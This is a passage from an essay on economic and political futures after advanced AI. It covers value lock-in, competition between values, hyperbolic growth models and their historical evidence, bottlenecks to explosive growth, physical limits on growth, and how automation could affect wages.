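Outsiders have also ended many regimes. Allied armies destroyed Hitler's promised thousand-year Reich after twelve years. Foreign countries can also weaken a government or change its policies without invading. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people in freer countries were visibly richer and happier. Japan had almost entirely suppressed guns but began to rearm after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would face none of these pressures because there would be no other countries.

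The next order would still face natural disasters. *AGI and Lock-in* uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the chance of a natural catastrophe ending or permanently crippling civilisation is about one in 10,000 per century. If that rate never changed, civilisation would have only a 37 percent chance of surviving a million years. But the worst asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions do most of their damage by filling the sky with dust and killing plants, and machines running on nuclear power would not need plants. They would also be immune to biological pandemics.

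The government would also have to watch its own population. Finnveden and colleagues consider, as an extreme case, assigning one loyal AI to every person. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power roughly equal to that of a human brain. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, seven times world output. They expect computing to get much cheaper, and a hundredfold fall in price would cut the cost to about 7 percent of 2022 world output. They doubt that any regime would need to go so far, since it might be enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

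An alien civilisation could still be stronger, though the paper cites models in which the first encounter is billions of years away. With that exception, the paper argues that a society could, more likely than not, remain stable for a trillion years.

The obvious objection is that nobody may ever dominate the world. The third claim in *AGI and Lock-in* assumes a dominant institution, and the paper acknowledges that getting rival powers to agree would probably be a bigger obstacle than the cost. MacAskill replies that lock-in might not need a single ruler. Two countries could build their armies to obey the same treaty, if each could inspect the other's machines well enough to trust them. Or defence might become so much easier than attack that every power could keep what it had. He thinks this might happen after settlers reach other stars, in which case the first division of the stars could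 last indefinitely.

These replies show that permanence doesn't require a world government, but each adds an assumption. MacAskill assumes that defenders' advantage would last through every future invention, whereas castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers found better weapons. He thinks the advantage could last if technology eventually reached its limits and there were no more weapons to invent. Until then, a divided world could go on changing much as the present one does.

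### Which decisions might last

If an order can become permanent, the decisions people make while it forms matter a great deal, and they may have little time to make them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. They point out that if the twentieth century had run ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

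On this view, several decisions could outlast the people who make them. Governments will have to choose whether automated armies obey the law or a particular leader. Someone will have to decide who may claim resources in space and whether digital beings have rights. Diplomats might sign treaties that machines would keep enforcing after both sides regretted them. Individuals could make lasting choices too. A religious believer might alter their own brain so that no evidence could shake their faith or their wish to keep it.

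A small early lead could also become permanent. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a toy example in which growth keeps accelerating, so that an economy's size is $e^{t^2}$ at time $t$. If one country is a single unit of time ahead of another on the same curve, its economy is larger by a factor of

$$\frac{e^{(t+1)^2}}{e^{t^2}} = e^{2t+1}$$

This is about 20 when $t$ is 1 and about 150 when $t$ is 2. Under ordinary exponential growth, where the size is $e^t$, the leader would stay about 2.7 times larger. The example therefore depends on growth continuing to accelerate, and the gap would not widen this way in a steady era like the ones Hanson describes.

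Rulers would not need all the technology for lock-in at the start. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill proposes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government that can secure its power for ten years might use that time to develop the means of securing it for another twenty, then another forty, and so on. If each term were twice as long as the last, the government would pass a million years by the end of its seventeenth term. But it has to succeed every time. The chance of completing all seventeen terms is about 17 percent if each has a 90 percent chance of success, and about 84 percent if each has a 99 percent chance. The argument works only if the regime gets much better at holding power, and does so quickly enough to survive its early terms.

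MacAskill thinks the process that leads to a permanent order may already have started. The American founders wrote liberal values into a constitution that has lasted more than two centuries. If the United States led the world into the age of superintelligence and used AGI to enforce institutions based on those values, the founders would have shaped the very distant future.

Sceptics point out that civilisation has always been in flux and that very little has lasted. MacAskill answers by comparing it to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but always comes to rest. The comparison is fair only if something slows society down as friction slows the wheel, and he proposes his mechanisms as candidates. They show that permanent rule may become possible, but Finnveden and colleagues accept that hardly anyone may want to create an institution that they could not later change. A government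 could still become permanent without ever deciding to, by repeatedly extending its own security.

### Whether competition would keep changing values

In a July 2025 talk called *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values might lose if nobody stopped powers with different values from competing, even if machines did all the work and reliably pursued their owners' goals. People could then be useless as workers and still have their values represented, much as parents who can't fight can protect their children by hiring a security guard.

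Some competition hurts everyone, as when two countries build arsenals that both would prefer not to need. Better technology might help them agree on limits. Carlsmith was more worried about values that are themselves a handicap in competition. The strategy-stealing assumption is the optimistic view that no such values exist. Under this assumption, someone who wants happiness can gain resources in all the same ways as a maker of paperclips, and differs only in how they eventually use them.

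Carlsmith's counterexample is a "locust", a being that wants only to grow and to consume resources as fast as it can. If burning a galaxy would get a traveller to the next one 1 percent sooner, anyone who wanted the galaxy for something, even for paperclips, would refuse, and the locust would get ahead. Nobody could talk it into a truce, because it wants to burn galaxies. Less exotic handicaps include a refusal to lie, a duty to protect fragile human bodies, a habit of stopping to reflect, and the effort of keeping one's own values from drifting. A government that devoted much of its resources to preserving its values might lose to one that didn't care what its successors valued.

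How much this matters depends on war in space, which nobody knows much about. A commenter on the published talk thought there was about an 80 percent chance that defenders would have the advantage, in which case locusts could not take what others already held. Carlsmith was also unsure how bad a world of locusts would be, because they would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and might be conscious.

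*Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December 2025) gives a more hopeful view of competition. Millidge observed that plankton compete fiercely in a nearly uniform ocean, yet no single species has replaced the rest. When one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it. He argued that human kindness and loyalty also arose from harsh competition, because groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't. Societies of AI systems might develop similar values for the same reason.

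Millidge listed conditions for cooperation, including roughly equal power, repeated dealings and good memories. He also thought minds must be unable to calculate the best moment for every betrayal, since people rely on rules such as "do not steal" partly because they can't work out each case. He conceded that AI systems might not meet these conditions. Even if they did, cooperation among equals would give them little reason to be kind to people who had nothing to trade.

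Preventing a world of locusts requires forbidding some values or restricting who may expand into space, and that takes much the same power as lock-in. Carlsmith concluded that the best futures would probably need a good deal of such control, and he found that frightening. He had earlier discussed Hanson's complaint that people who worry about AI want too much control over the values of the future. He found parts of it implausible but thought it pointed to a real discomfort.

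Hanson himself thinks values drift whether or not anyone approves. In *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024), he argued that cultures evolve somewhat like species. When the world had thousands of small, separate cultures, those with harmful customs tended to shrink or disappear. Trade and modern communications have since merged most of them into a few very large ones. War, famine and disease now destroy cultures less often, and customs change faster. Harmful norms can therefore spread for a long time before anything corrects them. Hanson's main example is the fall in birth rates.

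If he is right, a world government that relied on people would be unlikely to keep its founders' values, because each generation would have to relearn the culture and would learn it slightly differently. Stored minds would avoid that problem, but they would also preserve the founders' mistakes. With no rival societies to compare itself with, the government might never discover them.

A possible compromise is to make everything stable except a few approved ways of changing, such as elections or moral debate. Ord has proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would first make itself safe and then spend as long as it needed deciding what to do with the future. Hanson called this a "crazy bad idea" in a 2021 blog post. To stop anyone from acting before the debate was over, a government would need enough power to control the world for centuries, and it could use the same power to make sure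 the debate never ended.

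## Whether growth would become steady again

The four views disagree about economic growth. Hanson expects it to settle at a much higher rate, Karpathy expects about 2 percent a year to continue, and a permanent government might stop it. Growth is the easiest part of a settled order to measure, but steady growth is hard to explain because an economy grows at a constant rate only under special conditions.

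### An equation that reaches infinity

Suppose that an economy's output, $Y$, changes over time according to

$$\frac{dY}{dt} = aY^{1+b}$$

Here $a$ is a positive constant, and $b$ determines how much growth depends on the size of the economy. Dividing both sides by $Y$ shows that the growth rate is $aY^b$. If $b$ is zero, the growth rate is always $a$, and the economy grows exponentially, as it does within each of Hanson's eras. If $b$ is positive, a larger economy grows faster. With $b = 0.5$, for example, an economy that becomes four times as large will grow twice as fast. This is hyperbolic growth, and solving the equation shows where it leads:

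$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{(1 - abY_0^b\,t)^{1/b}}, \qquad t^* = \frac{1}{abY_0^b}$$

$Y_0$ is output today. At time $t^*$, the bracket reaches zero and output becomes infinite. Today's growth rate is $aY_0^b$, so $t^*$ is one divided by the product of $b$ and that rate. If growth is 2 percent today and $b$ is 0.5, output becomes infinite in $1/(0.5 \times 0.02) = 100$ years.

| Years from now | Growth rate at that moment | Output, as a multiple of today's | Output if growth stayed at 2% |
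|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 4% | 4 | 2.7 |
| 90 | 20% | 100 | 6 |
| 99 | 200% | 10,000 | 7.2 |

The first doubling takes 29 years, the next 21, then 15, then 10. Each takes about 71 percent as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a century.

If $b$ is negative, growth slows. With $b = -0.5$, growth that starts at 2 percent falls to 1 percent after a century. Growth stays steady only if $b$ is exactly zero. Even $b = 0.05$, which would be hard to notice in a few decades of data, takes output to infinity in a thousand years. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, makes a similar point about the standard models in economics. Growth in these models is steady only because economists assume that something important, usually technology or population, grows at a fixed rate that the models don't explain.

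No economy can produce an infinite amount, so the equation must stop working before $t^*$. In his essay for Coefficient Giving, Roodman suggests that it leaves out the time inventions take to spread, because it assumes that every improvement immediately speeds up the next one. He suggests that it also leaves out natural resources. When he added a resource that the economy used up faster than sunlight could replace it, output shot up and then collapsed.

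The infinity is therefore a sign that something missing from the equation will become important before output gets there. Growth could still become extraordinarily fast before then. In the example above, output takes less than a month to double only in the last three and a half months, when it is already more than 100,000 times today's level. The equation could fail well before that point and still have described an enormous change.

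### Whether the historical record fits

The economist Michael Kremer fitted an equation of this kind to world population in *Population Growth and Technological Change: One Million B.C. to 1990* (1993). He found that for most of history the population's growth rate had risen roughly in proportion to its size, so $b$ was about 1. He argued that this happened because a larger population has more ideas, and everyone can use a good idea at once. Better ideas then produce more food, which supports a larger population.

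Roodman studied output instead. His main series starts in 10,000 BC, with four million people living on $400 a year each, and ends in 2019, with world output at about $74 trillion. He estimated that $b$ was 0.55. He added random shocks to the model, so that a plague or a lucky invention could change the course of events for centuries, and used it to simulate twenty alternative histories from 10,000 BC. In one, growth exploded before 3000 BC. In others, it still had not exploded by AD 5000.

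In Roodman's model, starting from 2019, the median date for infinite output is 2047, give or take 16 years, and the chance that output never becomes infinite is one in $10^{69}$. That chance assumes the model is right, which is the main thing in doubt. Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, but he takes the result as evidence that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest and could either grow enormously or collapse.

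Roodman also tested the model by fitting it only to the data before a given date and comparing its forecast with what happened next. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulated paths that started in 1700. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also surprisingly high, and all four figures since 1990 were surprisingly low. The Industrial Revolution was therefore a sharper break than the model allows for, and recent growth has been slower than it predicts. By a rough calculation using the simple equation with $b = 0.55$, output would have had to grow about 6.5 percent a year in 2019 to reach infinity in 2047. Actual growth since 2000 had averaged about 3.7 percent a year, which moves the date to around 2069.

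In *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel doubts that the data can support a hyperbolic growth curve. He traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He thought newer archaeological data weakly contradicted the hyperbolic pattern. Growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, in his view, but this could have been a one-off change rather than part of a much older trend.

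An error in one ancient population estimate could create or remove an apparent acceleration in growth. If the world's population doubled between AD 1 and 1500, it grew by about 0.046 percent a year. If the population in AD 1 was 50 percent larger than estimated, growth was only 0.019 percent a year.

In the discussion that followed, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were too unreliable to use. He still preferred continuous acceleration to three separate eras of exponential growth, because it needs fewer adjustable numbers and fits the period after 1500 much better. Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly argued against $b = 1$, but that any value above zero eventually leads to infinity. He added that Hanson's separate jumps have much the same outcome, because each new era is shorter than the one before and the next jump would come sooner.

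Roodman is right about the mathematics, but Garfinkel's doubts extend beyond the value of $b$. If we can't tell whether growth was rising before about 1500, we can't tell whether $b$ was above zero. There is strong evidence for only one acceleration, the one around the Industrial Revolution. That shows growth can change dramatically, but a single case is little evidence of whether it will do so again.

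### The singularity as a turning point

Growth has not sped up in recent decades. A blog post called *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the time of Christ. The first took about 1,000 years and the next 600, followed by 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. The 15-year doubling ended in 1975. The next took 20 years, and the one after that was taking longer still. *Hyperbolic growth* argues that growth will probably speed up again, because there have been other slow periods in history.

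A reader replied that this slowdown was different. By the reader's figures, the world economy had doubled three times since 1965 while its growth rate fell from about 6 percent to 3.5 percent. In all of earlier history, growth had sped up over three doublings, apart from rare fluctuations. Hanson measures history in doublings, and by that measure the slowdown takes up a much larger share of it than fifty years out of ten thousand.

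Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, argues that the acceleration has already ended. Korotayev began with a list of turning points since the formation of the galaxy, which the physicist Theodore Modis compiled and Kurzweil later used. If $y$ is the number of such events per year at date $t$, the list closely fits

$$y = \frac{2.054}{2029 - t}$$

This means about one turning point per thousand years around AD 1 and about one per century around 1800. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov had made a separate list, which gave almost the same curve and a date of 2027.

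Korotayev thinks the date marks an inflection point, after which change slows. He bases this on the failure of an earlier forecast. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population and jokingly announced that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. In Korotayev's rounded version, the population in millions is 215,000 divided by the number of years left until 2027. That gives 3.2 billion for 1960, close to the true figure of about 3 billion. For 2020 it gives nearly 31 billion, but the real population was under 8 billion. Population stopped following the curve decades before the supposed singularity, and Korotayev puts the turning point for both population and world output at about 1973.

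The population figures are good evidence that a hyperbola can describe the past very well and then fail. The lists of turning points are much weaker evidence. People remember recent events better, and someone who picked two or three important events from the last century, the last thousand years and the last ten thousand would get a similar curve whatever had happened. Korotayev says he had serious doubts about how Modis and Panov chose and dated their events. The agreement between their two independent lists reassured him, but Modis and Panov could easily have shared a bias towards the recent past. The date of the singularity is also less firm than the close fit suggests, since Panov's own calculation put it in 2004.

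Modis reaches a similar conclusion from his list. In 2002 he forecast that the rate of change would soon start to fall. Twenty years later, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* reported that an exponential trend would have produced three major milestones by then, in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had occurred. His own S-shaped curve puts the next milestone in about 2033, perhaps a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. This forecast is more definite than most, but testing it requires a judgment about what counts as a milestone. Someone who thought the deep-learning systems of the 2010s were as important as electricity would rate the two curves differently.

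Modis, in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues more generally that all natural growth that looks exponential eventually turns out to follow an S-curve. This is very plausible, but it doesn't help predict when the bend will come. In the S-curve equation that Sandberg uses for knowledge, growth has slowed by only 1 percent when knowledge reaches a hundredth of its limit, and by 10 percent when it reaches a tenth. It is therefore hard to estimate the limit from early data. There may also be more than one bend. *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity* forecasts a powerful new acceleration after the 2030s, partly in response to an ageing population, and then a slowdown around the end of the century.

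### Why growth stopped speeding up

The best explanation for the slowdown is that richer families began to have fewer children as countries industrialised, which broke the loop that Kremer described. World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since halved. Even if families had not become smaller, human biology would have limited growth, since a population can hardly grow by more than a few percent a year.

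This explains why growth stopped accelerating, but it explains less well why growth then stayed so steady. Roodman points out that US population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, while income per head kept rising at about the same pace. New ideas also take more research effort than they used to. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate that keeping computer chips improving at the usual rate takes over 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Rich countries have kept growing steadily partly by sending many more people to university and into research. They can't do this forever, so growth might have slowed from its steady 2 percent anyway.

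Machines could restart the loop because an economy can use its output to build more of them. Roodman illustrates the effect with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to four. The next generation can invest four times as much, so it adds four units to each stock. Each stock triples from two to six, and output rises ninefold to 36. If technology had stayed the same, output would only have doubled each generation.

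The example assumes that the economy can use its output to create more labour. Human societies largely stopped doing that when families became smaller, but a company that needs more artificial workers can buy more computers.

The same reasoning is a problem for Hanson. His formula for an economy whose factories make workers, $Y = AK$, gives steady growth because the technology, $A$, doesn't change. If the artificial workers also did research and raised $A$ by 10 percent a year, the growth rate itself would rise by 10 percent a year and double about every seven years. Output would stay finite, but growth would keep speeding up. Technology improved throughout the industrial era without speeding up growth, as Hanson could point out, but human workers were scarce then, and artificial workers would be plentiful in his scenario. For growth to become steady, something other than a shortage of workers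 would have to limit it.

### One task that machines can't do

That brake could be a task that machines can't do. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treat production and research as large collections of necessary tasks, and assume that machines gradually take over more of them. If machines eventually do every task, the loop from output to machines to ideas can run without people, so the size of the population no longer limits growth. If even one task still needs a person, slow progress on that task can hold back everything else.

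In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate with the researcher Tamay Besiroglu, the innovation economist Matt Clancy uses round numbers to explain how automation could keep growth steady. In his example, an invention requires many tasks, and each becomes 1 percent harder every year. If machines take over 1 percent of the tasks each year, the people who used to do them can move to the tasks that remain. The extra workers exactly make up for the extra difficulty, and growth stays at 2 percent. On this account, a century of automation helped keep growth going. But the balance depends on the two rates being equal, and the example doesn't explain why they would be.

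Besiroglu replied that AI could automate tasks much faster than this, and that even partial automation would have a very large effect. He thought output could rise by a factor of ten or a hundred even if AI could never do a quarter of all tasks. A simple formula shows how this could happen. Let $p$ be the share of tasks that machines do. Let $m$ be the amount that machines produce on each of these tasks, compared with today, and let $n$ be the amount that people produce on each of the others. If the tasks are strong complements, output compared with today might be

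$$Y = \frac{1}{\dfrac{p}{m} + \dfrac{1-p}{n}}$$

If machines do three-quarters of the tasks at almost unlimited speed while people do the remaining quarter as before, output rises fourfold and then stops growing. If all the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks has four times as many people, and output rises 16-fold. Real workers couldn't all switch so easily, so 16-fold is a generous estimate for this degree of complementarity.

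Such a rise would happen only once, and the growth rate would depend on how long it took. A 16-fold increase over 15 years means growth of about 20 percent a year, which would be an economic revolution, while the same increase over a century means 2.8 percent a year, which few people would notice. In both cases growth then depends again on how quickly people can do the work that machines can't, and it could become steady at a much higher level of output. Automating the last tasks would start another burst of growth.

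In their debate, Besiroglu and Clancy defined explosive growth as at least ten times the average rate of the past century for at least a decade. Assuming AI could do most or all human tasks, Besiroglu put the chance of such growth at 65 percent and Clancy put it at 10 to 20 percent. Near the end of the debate, Besiroglu said that anything from 25 to 75 percent would be reasonable.

Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow AI down. Most jobs involve doing something in the physical world, and robots may learn some of them no faster than human apprentices do. Crops need time to grow, and diseases need time to develop in a drug trial. Buildings need planning permission, new drugs need official approval, and many professions require a licence. Some work produces no overall progress even when it is done more cleverly, as when rival companies use better AI to advertise against each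 other. He didn't think any one of these would prevent explosive growth, but he expected them to add up.

Besiroglu thought that a society with a thousand times as much research effort would find ways around many of the delays. Engineers could launch dozens of different rocket designs at about the same time, instead of launching one, watching it explode and redesigning it. Better simulations could replace some experiments. He also thought that the possible profits would be large enough to lead governments to change the laws, since a country that kept AI out of its economy would give up a great deal.

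Besiroglu based part of his case on the rapid growth of computing power. He said the computation used to train AI systems had doubled every six months for a decade and had risen about 100-million-fold. These figures don't agree, because twenty doublings give only about a million-fold rise. Clancy's answer, that economic growth had not sped up at all over the same decade, holds with either figure. Besiroglu could reply that the systems weren't yet good enough to replace workers, which was true in 2023.

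Clancy's most useful point is that measured growth could increasingly depend on the industries AI has improved least. If AI makes one industry enormously productive and people don't want much more of what it makes, its prices fall and it becomes a smaller part of the economy, as farming did in the twentieth century. Besiroglu's strongest reply is that the least improved industries would also become the most profitable to automate. The debate therefore depends on whether inventors can remove bottlenecks faster than new ones appear, which neither debater claimed to know.

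### Looking for signs of an acceleration

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the Yale economist William Nordhaus tried to settle the question with statistics. He argued that the outcome depends on how easily information technology can replace other inputs, such as labour and energy. If it can replace them easily, fast progress in computing spreads to the whole economy; otherwise, the slowest-growing inputs eventually limit growth. In one simulation, Nordhaus held the number of workers constant and let information technology improve by 10 percent a year. With fairly easy substitution, the growth rate exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years.

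Nordhaus first examined American consumer spending since 1929 across 89 categories. Goods whose prices fell fastest tended to take a slightly smaller share of spending, as Clancy would expect, but the effect on overall growth was only about 0.1 percent a year. He then used six tests to look on the production side for an approaching singularity, which he defined as growth above 20 percent a year.

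| Question | Result | When growth might pass 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Can capital easily replace labour? | Unclear | – |
| Is productivity growth rising? | No | – |
| Is capital's share of income rising? | Yes | About 2100 |
| Is capital growing ever faster relative to output? | No | – |
| Is information technology a rising share of capital? | Yes | More than a century away |
| Are official figures missing a productivity boom? | No | – |

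The second and most direct test is growth in productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour and capital. In the United States, productivity growth rose until the 1950s and then fell, and it averaged about 1 percent a year from 2000 to 2014. Capital's share of income had been rising by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000, but Nordhaus warned that housing and measurement problems might account for much of this.

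These tests are good for detecting an acceleration that has already begun but much less useful for predicting one. Both dates in the table come from extending recent trends, and the dispute is about whether those trends will continue. The data end in 2015 at the latest, before large language models existed. In Hanson's imagined transition, growth looks normal two or three years before it becomes extraordinary, so the tests would give very little warning.

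More recent evidence comes from software, where AI has advanced furthest. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose results MIT Sloan summarised in September 2026, found that AI had raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180 percent. Releases of finished software rose by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. In another study, He et al. found that pull requests, the bundles of changes that programmers submit for review, were at 2.09 times their baseline. Like coding activity, pull requests are an intermediate step, so this doesn't show that users received twice as much useful software.

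The gap between 180 and 30 percent is what the theory of bottlenecks predicts. For a rough calculation, suppose that the same programmers achieved both figures and that the stages of a release, including coding, happen one after another. Coding must then have originally taken about 36 percent of the time. Even if it became instant, releases would rise by only 56 percent unless people or machines also got faster at deciding what to build, checking it and persuading customers to use it. AI may well speed up those stages too, which would raise the ceiling.

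For growth to take off, AI would also have to speed up the research that improves AI. Cunningham and co-authors judged that such feedback loops were not yet strong enough. Theorists still disagree about how strong they would need to be. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) reviews models whose predictions range from explosive growth to modest gains, and finds that the results depend heavily on the models' assumptions.

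National statistics show no explosion either. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in American business grew by between 2 and 3 percent in 2024. That was above the average of about 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019, but similar to growth during the boom that followed the spread of the internet. The figures may lag behind events. According to one of the papers that Ruan reviews, companies first have to spend heavily on retraining and reorganisation, which official statistics mostly miss, so productivity can look worse before it looks better. This possible lag is a reason to keep watching the figures, but it isn't evidence that a larger acceleration is coming.

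### How long fast growth could last

Physical limits apply to all of these theories. In *This Can't Go On* (2021), Karnofsky considers what would happen if output kept growing at 2 percent a year. In 8,200 years, which is less time than has passed since people began to farm, output would multiply by more than $10^{70}$. The galaxy contains fewer than $10^{70}$ atoms, so each atom would have to support more than one economy the size of today's, which is hard to imagine.

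Multiplying by $10^{70}$ takes about 233 doublings. At one doubling a month, as in Hanson's forecast, that would take less than 20 years. Limits on energy would probably matter much sooner. The world now uses about 20 trillion watts of power, and the table shows how soon energy use would reach two natural limits if it grew in step with output.

| Limit | Doublings | At 2% a year | At 20% a year | At one doubling a month |
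|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 13 | 460 years | 50 years | 13 months |
| The whole output of the Sun | 44 | 1,500 years | 170 years | Under 4 years |
| Output $10^{70}$ times today's | 233 | 8,100 years | 880 years | 19 years |

Output can grow faster than energy use, as it has in many rich countries. According to Nordhaus, ENIAC, an electronic computer from the 1940s, needed about ten trillion times as much power as a 2016 desktop computer for the same amount of calculation. If the whole economy could repeat that improvement, output could double another 43 times. At one doubling a month, that would delay reaching the limits by about three and a half years.

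People might also come to value the same materials much more highly, so no physical law sets an exact maximum for output measured in money. But such growth would have to come entirely from better ways of arranging a fixed amount of matter and energy, and inventors probably could not keep finding arrangements twice as good every month for very long.

Expanding into space would help growth only to a limited extent. Nothing travels faster than light, so during a 19-year boom settlers could reach only the nearest few stars. Even if they spread in every direction at a constant speed, the volume they reached after $t$ years would grow in proportion to $t^3$. Its growth rate would be $3/t$, which is 3 percent a year after a century and 0.3 percent after a thousand years. Once people had found the best uses for matter and energy, the economy could grow no faster than that volume.

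The limits therefore make a later slowdown very likely, whether growth is hyperbolic or follows one of Hanson's steady eras. An era of monthly doublings could hardly last more than a few decades and would probably end within a few years. Growth of 20 percent a year could continue for a human lifetime, perhaps several. If some tasks always need people, growth could settle down long before it reached any physical limit.

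A slowdown could be severe. Roodman's simulated economy collapsed after using up its natural resources, and people in an economy that doubled every month would have very little time to notice such a mistake, let alone correct it. If the economy avoided collapse, most people who lived through the boom would spend most of their lives in the much slower economy that followed.

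## Whether people would still earn their living by work

Growth could become steady again and still leave most people with no way to share in it. Since industrialisation, most adults have lived on wages, and wages eventually rose with output. The comparison with the Industrial Revolution depends heavily on whether both would remain true, because most people would lose their income if they lost their work.

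In the Clearer Thinking interview *What impact will AI have on jobs and the economy?* (2026), the economist Anton Korinek said that industrialisation moved the economy from being based mainly on land to being based mainly on labour. He thinks AI could move it again, to capital such as computers and robots, and greatly reduce labour's share of income, which is now two-thirds.

### What happened to British wages

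The first industrial workers waited a long time for higher pay. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) named this delay after Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of English workers in the 1840s. Allen compared output per worker with the real wage (the wage adjusted for the cost of living).

| Period | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
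| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

A 12 percent rise in wages over sixty years is about 0.2 percent a year, which a worker would hardly have noticed. According to Allen, new technology made capital scarce and therefore profitable. The rate of profit rose from about 10 percent in the late eighteenth century to over 20 percent in the middle of the nineteenth. In his account, owners reinvested much of these profits, and by about 1840 they had built enough mills, machines and railways for wages to start rising with output.

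Historians dispute the figures. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, calculates that output per worker rose by 39 percent between 1780 and 1840. He also cites two newer estimates of the rise in real wages over the same years, 46.5 percent by Gregory Clark and 35 percent by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf. With either estimate, the pause almost disappears. Allen finds Clark's figures unconvincing, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of the newer wage series.

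Even with the older wage data, Crafts disagrees with Allen about who gained. Labour's share of national income fell from 56 percent in 1800 to 44 percent in 1860 in Allen's figures, but rose to 60 percent in Crafts's. The difference comes from prices, because cotton cloth and other exports were getting cheaper much faster than the things workers bought. The wages cloth employers paid therefore rose about as fast as the value of what each worker made, although those wages bought little more food. Profits did take a larger share of national income, but mostly at the expense of landlords.

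Crafts also notes that the population grew by more than 1 percent a year between 1770 and 1820. He estimates that in earlier times such growth would have cut wages by about a quarter, so a small rise was quite a good result. He warns that economists looking for a case in which labour-saving machines sharply reduced labour's share "must look elsewhere".

All of these historians agree that wages were much higher by 1900. But every mill needed workers, and every new railway needed drivers and clerks, so more capital raised the demand for labour. The British record is useful for judging how long people might wait for higher pay, but much less so for judging what would happen if the new machines could run themselves.

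### The rising sea

Hanson's article in IEEE Spectrum uses a landscape to explain when machines raise wages and when they lower them. Each piece of land is a task, and its height shows how much better people are than machines at that task. Gourmet cooking and elite hairdressing are on high ground. Machines do the tasks under the sea, and people and machines are about equally good at the tasks along the shore. The sea rises as machines become cheaper or more capable.

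Machines substitute for people in tasks they have newly learned to do, and the workers who did those tasks lose their jobs or accept lower pay. In tasks machines still can't do, they complement people, because cheaper machine work makes the human part of the job more valuable. When factories began mass-producing cars, saddle makers and stable hands earned less. But a good car design could now sell in huge numbers, so designers earned more, and so did machinists. Hanson thinks the complementary effect has been stronger so far.

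Automation might not keep raising wages. Suppose that a vast group of tasks are almost equally hard to automate. Until machines can do them, each advance automates only a few easier tasks and makes the remaining work more valuable. Then one more small advance lets machines do the whole group. Wages could rise for two centuries and collapse soon afterwards, without any sudden leap in technology.

Hanson expected machines to become able to do most remaining jobs at about the same time, because he expected ems (emulations of human brains), whose strengths and weaknesses would closely match those of humans. AI software is much more uneven, so it may take over some jobs well before others. Korinek says that purely mental work makes up only 10 to 20 percent of the economy, depending on how one measures it. Much of the rest may not be automated until robots improve.

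Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, turn a similar idea into mathematics. As in the earlier example of growth held back by human tasks, machines can do a share $p$ of many complementary tasks and people have to do the others. If $K$ units of capital and $L$ workers spread themselves evenly over their own tasks, one version of the model gives output $Y$ and the wage $w$ as

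$$Y = \frac{1}{\dfrac{p^2}{K} + \dfrac{(1-p)^2}{L}}, \qquad w = Y^2\,\frac{(1-p)^2}{L^2}$$

The wage is the amount that one more worker would add to output. With ten units of capital for each worker, the formulas give these results:

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
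| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 91% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

At first, workers are scarce, and their pay more than quadruples. Later, they crowd into too few tasks. Between 80 and 91 percent automation, the wage falls by almost three-quarters while output rises a little. Beyond 91 percent, so little human-only work is left that some workers have to compete directly with machines, and nobody will pay a worker more than the equivalent machine costs.

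More capital can postpone a fall in wages. If machines can do 80 percent of tasks and the amount of capital doubles, the wage rises from 3.7 to 7.7. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as depending on a race between automation and capital accumulation. Allen explains the end of Engels' pause in the same way.

### Why people might do better than horses

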